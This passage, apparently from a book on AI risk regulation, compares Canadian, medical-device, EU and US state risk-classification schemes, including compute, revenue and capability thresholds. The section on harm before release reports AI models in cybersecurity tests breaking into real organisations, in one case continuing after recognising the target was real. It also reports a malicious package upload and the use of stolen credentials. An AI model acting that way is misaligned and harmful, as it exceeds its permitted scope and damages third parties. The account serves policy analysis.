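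Sunstein says that people who worry about irreversibility usually mean one of two things. Some are concerned with option value, and it makes sense to spend more to stay flexible while waiting for better information. Others mean that a loss is different in kind from a loss of money, as when a species of tiger dies out. That doesn't make the tiger infinitely valuable, and Sunstein admits that no particular policy follows from this second meaning.

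Pols and Romijn reply that a definition of irreversibility is useless if it counts every change as irreversible, or none. Theirs excludes the holiday in Greece, because the couple can go somewhere else next July. It also requires a clear departure from a stable state of affairs. If the last tigers are about to eat the last antelopes, and killing the tigers is the only way to save the antelopes, one species will disappear whatever anyone does, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

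Sunstein's objection refutes the claim that irreversible actions are always wrong. It weakens the argument from option value much less, because that argument already counts the losses from delay. In the worked example, the company that waits permanently loses a year of benefits, and waiting is still better, though by only 1. Waiting is better because the company can still deploy next year, whereas a company that has already deployed a harmful system can't undo the loss. If the people who need the system will die before next year, that difference disappears, and we can only compare the losses.

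Flexibility isn't always desirable either. Sunstein notes that people sometimes go to some trouble to get rid of it, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, and as nations do when they adopt constitutions. Published weights can appeal to a university for a similar reason, because it can build on the model without worrying that the developer will withdraw it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

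Keeping a choice open helps little if nobody has the power to act on it once the information arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that this is the usual situation. Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he thought a technology is easiest for society to control early, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". Firms have invested in the technology, customers have arranged their lives around it, and both will resist changing it.

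In terms of the worked example, the company can learn only by deploying the system, and *c* rises while it learns. A company might expect to stop a harmful system at a total loss of 10. If that loss has risen to 95 by the time anyone notices the harm, the plan was worth 8.5, not 17. Part of the increase may be psychological. Sunstein describes a 1989 case in which the American judge Stephen Breyer argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. He wanted courts to consider this when deciding whether to halt a project that had gone ahead without a proper environmental assessment.

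Collingridge's main remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct. These tend to have low fixed costs and short lead times, and to consist of many small units rather than a few huge ones. He contrasted them with nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. The drawback is that small units give up some economies of scale. Genus and Stirling also criticize him for never explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over it.

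The dilemma is less general than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that compares it with several decades of experience, points out that a new technology may cause familiar kinds of harm. A new type of engine, for example, may emit pollutants that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Civil aviation is harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run it, with several layers of protection. After biologists began combining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, they observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed research under tighter laboratory rules.

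According to the article, control is hardest when scientists have yet to discover how a technology causes harm. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when scientists found, in the 1970s, that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Control is also difficult when the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile product, such as a smartphone, or when one term covers many different activities, as "artificial intelligence" does.

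Even successful regulation often came late. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators required cleaner ones. The article counts this as a success only if nature doesn't collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Old cars eventually wear out and cleaner ones replace them, so late rules can still be mostly effective. A rule that arrives after a heritable gene edit or the publication of a model's weights can prevent the next case but does little about the first, so any check on the first has to come beforehand.

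## How a risk level is assigned

If a system has to be checked before anyone uses it, officials can't wait for evidence of harm to decide how strict the check should be, so they sort systems by risk in advance. Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire, medical-device regulators use a nine-cell matrix, and the European Union lists particular uses in its AI Act. The choice of method can change the rating. One Canadian benefits program was rated at the lowest of four levels, but it would probably count as high-risk in the EU.

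### Canada's points score

Canadian officials first check whether a system needs a risk score. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits the requirement to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The requirement covers a program that sorts applications by criteria it developed itself, even if an officer makes the final decision. It doesn't cover spam filters or programs that sort applications by age and province under clear legal rules. A pilot needs a score as soon as its results help to decide real cases, but a laboratory experiment doesn't. About 97 federal institutions have to follow these rules, but the Canada Revenue Agency doesn't because its founding statute exempts it.

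Departments must use a questionnaire to score each system in scope. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
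| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system at Level I, which means little or no impact. Level II (moderate impact) runs from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% up. A system with 85 points scores 50.3% of the maximum, which falls in the gap between Levels II and III.

Suppose a system gets the maximum score for both its impact and the type of decision it makes. It threatens people's rights, health and income, and its effects can't be undone. Its total is 52 + 8 = 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Yet the 2023 text of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat policy behind the questionnaire, describes the effects of Level II decisions as often "likely reversible and short-term". It uses "irreversible and perpetual" only for Level IV.

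The example is an extreme case, because no real system would score zero in the other four areas. But the system would need about 26 more points to reach Level III and about 68 of the remaining 109 to reach Level IV, all from questions about the project, the software and the data. A system with the maximum score in those four areas and no points for impact or decision type would score 64%, which is Level III.

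This happens because the questionnaire adds its scores together, so complicated data can raise the total for a system that can't do serious harm, and even the worst possible impact adds no more than 52 points. The formula for expected harm multiplies its terms instead, so such a system would get a low result however complicated its data were.

Some of this is deliberate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by its importance relative to the others, and a system gets more points if it uses personal data. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat proposed describing the levels by context and data as well as effects, to match the questionnaire better. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the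 Secretariat's 2026 guidance on the questionnaire says that the levels vary with context, data and effects. The broader wording matches the scoring better, but it doesn't help someone who suffers permanent harm from a simple system with simple data.

### Points off for precautions

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done about the risks, such as consulting people, checking its data and keeping an audit trail. A department that earns at least 80% of these points takes 15% off its raw risk score. For example, a system with 90 raw points is at 53%, or Level III. The deduction leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves the system down to Level II. The same happens to any system with a raw score between about 86 and 99. With the deduction, a system reaches Level IV at a raw score of about 150 instead of 128.

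Giving credit for precautions makes sense because they can make a system less dangerous, but the credit is all or nothing. A single answer about record-keeping may determine whether a department reaches 62 mitigation points and gets the full deduction, or stays at 61 and gets none. The precautions also don't have to address the system's main danger. A department might earn most of its points for privacy and audit trails when the main danger is that the software will refuse sick people a benefit they need.

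The fall to Level II can also remove a safeguard, because the 2023 directive required a human to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. Black and Baldwin's warning about sites that are low-risk only because somebody manages them well applies here. If the department later stops taking the measures that earned the deduction, its system belongs at Level III again, but the level won't change until someone completes a new assessment.

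### Unknown answers

The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that doesn't know whether its decisions are reversible therefore scores no higher than one that has confirmed they are. This is the opposite of the proposal in the scholarly article on the AI Act's logic to match oversight to a risk's uncertainty as well as its severity.

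The instruction is defensible because departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when they know little about the finished system. If they had to assume the worst about everything, most projects would begin at a high level, and the results would be of little use for planning. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch, when they should be able to replace many of their guesses. But the instruction also applies to that second round, and a department may still not know how long the effects of a wrong decision will last.

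A better rule would be to calculate two scores, one using the lowest-scoring option for each unknown answer and one using the highest. If both scores give Level II, the missing information doesn't affect the level. If one gives Level I and the other Level III, the department should find out more before it launches the system.

### A published assessment

Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can see how they answer the questions. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) lists the employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have assessed their systems this way.

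Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning tool for Employment Insurance, the benefit in this section's opening example. The department has to recalculate a benefit when it receives new information about the claim. It has had about 300,000 such recalculations a year since 2013, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The tool predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the tool predicts no change and have its officers work on the others.

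The tool scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Questions about data produced 18 of those points. The department got 4 points because the tool combines data from several sources and another 4 because it connects to other IT systems. Its answers on reversibility, duration, rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment earned 1 point each, for a total of 7, compared with 8 for those two technical features. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so the points for each answer may have changed since.

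Several of the answers are debatable. The department answered that the stakes were not very high and that its clients, many of whom have lost their jobs, were not particularly vulnerable. It also had to explain its impact ratings in six text boxes. Three contain the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, and two contain the same sentence about freeing officers for other work. Only the box on economic interests mentions that the tool could hurt someone, by closing the case of a person who was owed more money.

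In that box, the department states that the tool "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of 90%". If this means that one closure in ten is wrong, 10,000 closures would include 1,000 mistakes, and some of the claimants affected would be underpaid. Agents randomly check cases with no expected change, and officers recalculate the benefits if a claimant asks about the file, so they would find some of the mistakes. Level I may be right if the underpayments are small and the department can repay them, but a reader can't tell from the explanations whether that is the case.

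*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews and finds little discussion of why the tool might have bad effects. The paper also criticizes yes-or-no questions that seem subjective, such as whether the stakes are very high, and leave no room to elaborate. The government's 2025 revision added more detailed questions and more space for explanations. The extra space will help only if someone checks the answers and returns forms that repeat the same explanation for different questions.

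*Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. A department with a backlog of recalculations, for example, has a strong incentive to launch a tool that could help clear it. In 2024, the Treasury Board Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication. This would give a senior official a reason to read the assessment, but the same official runs the program and has to clear the backlog.

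### The medical-software matrix

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a framework for software that is itself a medical device rather than part of one. The framework assigns the software to a risk category, with IV the highest, based on only two factors, the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

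| Patient's condition | Output serves to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. Software drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, and informs it if nobody will act on the output in the near term. Triage guides what happens next, so a tool that ranks emergency patients belongs in the middle column, which puts it in Category III for critical patients. A program that identifies the type of stroke a patient is having from brain scans, so that doctors can choose the treatment at once, is in Category IV.

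Reversibility is part of the definition of a serious condition, which includes cases where timely treatment can limit irreversible consequences. It does not have its own row or column in the table.

The matrix avoids the main fault of the Canadian score because nothing can offset the severity of the patient's condition. Software for critical patients is always Category II or higher, even if its data are simple. But the matrix measures only what could happen to a patient and how directly the software could cause it. A program that is wrong once in a million cases gets the same category as one that is wrong once in a hundred, and a program in one clinic gets the same category as one in 5,000 hospitals. Regulators therefore need other evidence about likelihood and scope.

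The framework also relies on the manufacturer's description of what the software is for. For example, a company might sell a program that marks suspicious patches on skin photographs. If the company says that the marks tell a doctor which patients need a biopsy, the program drives clinical management. If the company calls them background information, the program only informs it, and its category may be lower. The code is the same in both cases, and a busy doctor may use it the same way. When software has several stated uses, the framework gives it the highest category that any of them would have. This stops a company from choosing the mildest stated use as the official one, but it doesn't account for uses that the company leaves out.

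### The European list

EU lawmakers judged whole types of use in advance and wrote the results into the AI Act. Article 5 prohibits some of them, including social scoring, building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Canada's score can't lead to a ban, because even a Level IV system may go ahead with the right approval. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals included a separate list of unacceptable uses, including some kinds of social scoring.

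The high-risk category comes below the prohibited uses, and a system can fall into it in two ways. The first is to be a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The Annex lists specific uses within each area, so timetabling software isn't high-risk just because a school uses it. General-purpose models have separate rules.

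Article 6 also exempts some systems that Annex III covers, if they pose no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify if it

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human's assessment or influencing it unless a person properly reviews it; or
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

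None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The company that supplies the system decides whether an exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and give it to the authorities if they ask.

A fixed list goes out of date, so the Act allows the European Commission to add uses to Annex III. It can do so only within the eight existing areas, and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already on the list. Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for judging that risk, including how far the system acts without human control, how many people it could harm, whether those people can avoid the outcome, and how easily someone can correct or reverse it.

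Under the last criterion, reversibility, the Commission must not consider an outcome easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. But the Commission can add a use to the list only if that use threatens one of these, so the outcomes it assesses will nearly always count as hard to reverse. A wrongly refused benefit that arrives a week late and a permanent disability could both fall into that category. The condition guards against companies that promise to correct their mistakes and then don't, but it means the criterion can hardly distinguish between systems.

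### The delay to the high-risk rules

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Guidelines on classifying these systems were still unfinished while lawmakers were considering a delay, according to a Council of the European Union document. The National Law Review reports that the delay came in the Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products. The Omnibus also prohibits AI systems for making non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

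Until those dates, none of the Act's high-risk duties apply, even to systems it classifies as high-risk. The delay gives companies time to read the guidelines before they have to follow them. The classification provides no protection yet, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

### Misclassification

The Employment Insurance tool would probably be high-risk in the EU because Annex III covers software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and the Act's recitals include unemployment support among these. The Act exempts software that only does preparatory work, but it would be hard to argue that sorting recalculations qualifies when the tool's predictions lead the agency to close cases. The exemption would be unavailable if the predictions amount to profiling. The Canadian and European results differ mainly because the Canadian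 method counts features of the system, while the European method starts from the kind of decision.

Errors near a boundary affect each method differently. In the Canadian score, a single wrong answer usually makes little difference, but it can change the level of a system close to a threshold. If two honest teams could differ by 5 points when they score the same system, a system scoring between about 81 and 90 points could be placed at either Level II or Level III. A bias across many answers is more serious because the errors add up. In the IMDRF matrix, moving one step along a row or column changes the category by one at most. A mistake about the European list can have a larger effect, because a system wrongly treated as exempt goes from the Act's strictest duties for lawful systems to few or none.

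People who want a lower risk level will adapt to whichever method they face, and this isn't always bad. A department that adds an audit trail to get its 62nd mitigation point still has an audit trail. If a company removes the feature that scores job applicants so that its program is no longer high-risk, the program does become less powerful. Gaming is harmful when it changes only the description, as when a company relabels a diagnosis as background information, because the person who receives the decision is no safer.

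All three methods begin with a judgement by the organisation that wants to use or sell the system, so a second reviewer is valuable. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports that Microsoft requires an impact assessment for every AI system, and a compliance review of that assessment, before development starts. However, that reviewer works for the company. An outside body could take a random sample of systems that organisations rated low-risk and score them again without seeing the original answers, much as Hampton wanted a small share of inspections to be random. The body could then estimate how often organisations rate their systems too low, without having to check every form.

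The methods also differ in whom they favour when the risk level is in doubt. Canada's instruction to use the lowest score favours the department. The IMDRF's rule about several uses favours the patient. The AI Act likewise favours the people a system affects, because a supplier whose system falls under Annex III has to find a reason why it isn't high-risk. Reversibility is a good guide to choosing a default. If a system's mistakes would be permanent, officials should assume the higher level until someone shows otherwise.

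A points score can accommodate this with one extra rule. Any system that could do severe and irreversible harm would start at Level III, and the points could raise its level but not lower it. The system with 60 points would then be at Level III rather than Level II.

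## General-purpose AI and the limits of ranking by domain

Canada's questionnaire, the medical-software matrix and the European list all start from what a system is for. That is hard to say of a general-purpose model, because the same model may write a birthday poem, tell a man whether his chest pain can wait until morning, and find a flaw in a bank's software. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, includes this breadth in its definition of a foundation model. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a model has broad training data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

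To rank a general-purpose model by domain, a regulator would have to pick one of its uses. If she picked a harmless one, such as writing poems, the model would escape scrutiny. The IMDRF framework ranks medical software with several stated uses by the most dangerous one, but the same rule would put every general-purpose model in the top category, and she still wouldn't know which ones to check first. The rule also depends on stated uses, and a company that sells "an assistant" may not state a medical use at all.

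Ranking by domain still works for products that companies build on top of a general-purpose model. A triage tool, for example, is high-risk in the EU because of its purpose, whatever model it runs on. Ranking by domain is harder to apply when people use the model directly. The man with chest pain typed his question into an ordinary chatbot, and a thief who uses the model to look for a way into the bank won't report that use to a regulator.

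### Harm before release

An AI system can also be dangerous before anyone puts it to use, which ranking by domain does not account for. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during the company's own tests. It had started looking for such incidents a week earlier, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of the software platform Hugging Face.

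Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models also ran without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses to prevent misuse of its released models, because the purpose was to measure what the models could do without those safeguards.

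Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, and it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it worked out that the machine was not part of the exercise. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the break-in.

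These models broke in through weak passwords and similar security gaps, which took little skill, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities. The research model had no customers or field of use, so a regulator who ranks products by domain would have had no basis for ranking it before the break-in.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. All four cases happened in environments from the same supplier. Disconnecting the test machines from the internet would have prevented them, but not a separate case that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was deliberately given internet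 access.

### Choosing something else to measure

If lawmakers can't set requirements by domain, they need to base them on some other quantity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the options for the state's governor. A threshold puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. American regulators, for instance, more closely supervise banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

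The quantity can describe the developer (such as its headcount or revenue), the cost of building the model, the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test), or its impact (such as how many businesses use it). The report recommends starting with whichever is closest to the purpose of the rule. Revenue is a sensible choice for a rule meant to protect start-ups from paperwork, but a rule meant to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous skill should be based on that skill.

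There are also three practical tests for the quantity that determines whether rules apply. The first is how early it can be known, because a developer can't follow rules about handling training data if it learns only after release that they applied. The other two are how hard the quantity is to measure and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

| Threshold | When the developer can know | How an outsider could check |
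|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Through whoever runs or monitors the computers |
| Revenue | At the end of the previous year | From the company's accounts |
| Measured capability | During or after training | By repeating the tests, with access to the model |
| Number of users | After release | From market data, with difficulty if others run their own copies |

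The quantities most closely tied to harm are at the bottom of the table, and they also become known last. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and it explains much of the appeal of compute, which can be measured early even though it is a poor measure of danger.

### Compute thresholds

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and a compute threshold counts them. A common rule of thumb for the total is

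operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, 10^25 operations was the default line in March 2025 for treating a model as posing "systemic risk", according to the California report, so this model would be above it. California and New York set their line at 10^26, so the same model would be below theirs.

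California's SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer applies. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 2 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model passes the 10^26 threshold and is covered. A company also counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. It therefore has duties before the model is finished, which would be hard to achieve with a list of uses.

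Training compute is only a rough proxy for a model's capability, and capability is only a rough proxy for the harm the model could do. Models for images or sound need very different amounts of compute from models for text, so one threshold can't suit them all. Training compute also doesn't measure what happens to a model after training. A model that stays on one laboratory's computers can have the same total as one that 50 million people use every day. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, and the training total doesn't include that computing.

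These thresholds become outdated mainly because of efficiency gains. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given skill every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would take 8 × 10^25 next year, which is below the American line. After five years it would take 5 × 10^24, which is below the European line, yet be just as good at finding flaws in the bank's software. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper and developers use more of it, so in five years a mediocre model may well exceed 10^26. A fixed line can thus miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. Moving it in either direction would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

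Some models below the threshold may be close copies of models above it. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, at much lower cost. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered distilled models, but the final version doesn't, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. There is a good case for leaving them out, since most are cheap, weak and useful, and it isn't obvious how much of the larger model's computing to attribute to the smaller one. But the exclusion applies even if a distilled model inherits a dangerous skill from the larger one.

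California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions, and it has to consider the same practical tests as the California report. The department can only advise, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it. The European act is more flexible, because the regulator can also consider a model's size, data, energy use, test results or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a dangerous model that none of the numerical measures identify.

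Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be used alone. If lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. That seems right, since a company can estimate compute from a budget, but the filter doesn't help with a model it has already let through.

### The $500 million line

California, New York and Illinois add a revenue test to the compute threshold. A company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and it becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under California's SB 53, all frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report the most serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also write and follow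 a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and assess the dangers of using their own models internally.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. It approximates a company's ability to pay for compliance, and a stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But Shavell's point about firms that can't pay for the harm they do is a reason to check small developers more closely. A company with $100 million in revenue and a model that could help someone build a weapon has lighter duties in all three states than a company with $600 million in revenue and the same model.

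Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size for this reason. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. They also worry that a size test could cover a huge retailer that is merely trying out AI. The state laws would not cover that retailer unless it also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but they can still miss small developers with potentially risky models.

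The revenue threshold also becomes outdated, though less so than the compute threshold. A company that earned $400 million last year and will earn $3 billion this year doesn't count as large until January, even if it releases its most powerful model in March. As the industry grows, more developers will cross the threshold without becoming any more dangerous. But revenue is relatively easy to check, and because affiliates count, a company can't avoid the requirements by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

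### What the three state laws cover

The three laws are now so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act, unlike California's law, exempts universities engaged in academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

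Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and start hiring an independent auditor every year. The other two states don't require these audits. New York's thresholds match California's in the amended text published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. That text doesn't contain the $100 million computing-cost test or the 100-person harm threshold that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still attribute to New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

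All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

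The words "single incident" exclude a lot of harm that builds up across separate cases. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about chest pain to a million people and 100 of them die in 100 different towns, the death toll is twice the number in the definition, but the deaths are not a single incident. The farms that each let a little effluent into the river cause harm in the same way. Medical-device law may cover the chatbot if its maker sells it for giving medical advice, but makers of general-purpose models typically don't.

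The break-ins by Anthropic's models would probably fall outside the reporting duty as well. In California and New York, a "critical safety incident" must involve death, bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's account mentions no injuries or losses on that scale, and the company found no attempts to evade oversight. The tests were also not "deployments" under the two laws, because the term excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. Both laws require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but a developer could do that conscientiously and still not have to tell the state that its models had broken into three companies.

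### Measured capability

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. The developer describes a dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, then chooses tests for it and decides what result would count as having the skill. The developer runs the tests, usually with the safeguards off, and if the model passes, has to add protections before going further.

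OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Both levels require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has likewise tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. SB 53 made this voluntary practice mandatory for large developers. They must define their own thresholds (possibly in several tiers), assess their models against them, and review their safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

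A capability threshold is the closest of the three substitutes to what lawmakers worry about. A small distilled model that can attack a power grid would reach the threshold no matter how little computing power it took to train. But there is less agreement on what hacking ability is and how to test for it than there is for lead, which American law limits to 100 parts per million in children's products. Bommasani and colleagues regard capability thresholds as promising but say it is still unclear which evaluations people should trust.

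A capability score also doesn't measure how a model will behave. Anthropic estimates that its internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5, but the research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, and Mythos 5 didn't. The difference may have been partly luck, because the research model continued the attack most of the time when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run. When they edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. A hacking test would have given the two models similar scores, and because the break-ins relied on weak passwords, a threshold set for expert hacking might not have detected the danger.

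Rules like OpenAI's for Critical models also require a developer to protect a dangerous model during development, before it may know that the model is dangerous. The developer finds that out by testing, and at Anthropic the tests themselves caused the harm. A developer therefore has to take precautions before it has the results, based on a guess about what the model might be able to do, and compute is one of the few things it can base that guess on.

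The description of a dangerous skill stays valid much longer than the tests for it. A weapon that kills thousands will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest, and someone has to write a harder one. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and by the time of Mythos 5 it was also using tests in which models try to find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

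### Developers who grade themselves

Under the state laws, the developer decides which skills to measure, where to set the threshold and whether its model has crossed it. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines give the framework some force, but they also give developers a reason to promise little, because a strict threshold exposes a company to fines that a vague one does not.

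The California report cites an earlier New York AI law as a warning. The law let companies decide whether it applied to them, and many apparently decided that it didn't, which researchers call null compliance. Compute and revenue thresholds leave companies less discretion, because their electricity bills and accounts provide evidence of both.

Anthropic's own reports show that an assessment can depend heavily on how the grader reads the evidence, even when the grader is candid. In July, the company described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as intended), relying heavily on the models' written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation. It withdrew this reading in September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had interpreted the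 evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. It also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

The revision made Anthropic look worse, so it is hard to accuse the company of assessing itself leniently. But for more than a month only the milder version was available, and nobody outside the company could have corrected it without the transcripts. Anthropic has since voluntarily agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access for an investigation of at least eight weeks. A less candid developer could have refused.

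Illinois's audits will help with only part of this. From 2028, auditors will examine whether large developers comply with the law, but the law lets developers set their own thresholds. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully followed a lax framework. Judging the framework itself too lax would require a standard that the company didn't write, such as thresholds agreed across the industry or test results from a government institute.

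### Uses, models or developers

Many people respond to these difficulties by arguing that the law should regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. The same model may write poems and rank patients, but only the second use can kill someone. Hospital and bank regulators know their own fields, so they can judge uses there without guessing what 10^26 operations means. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing authorities can deal with some AI risks without new AI-specific powers. Rules about use also don't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, and they don't burden a student who trains a small model.

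These are strong reasons for regulating triage tools and loan software by use. They are weaker for criminal misuse, since the people responsible won't comply, and weaker still for published weights, which no one can recall once a bad use has appeared. As with the song software, looking for a fault once in a shared model also takes less work than looking for it in every product built on that model. Regulating uses would not have addressed Anthropic's break-ins either, because they happened before there was a use to regulate.

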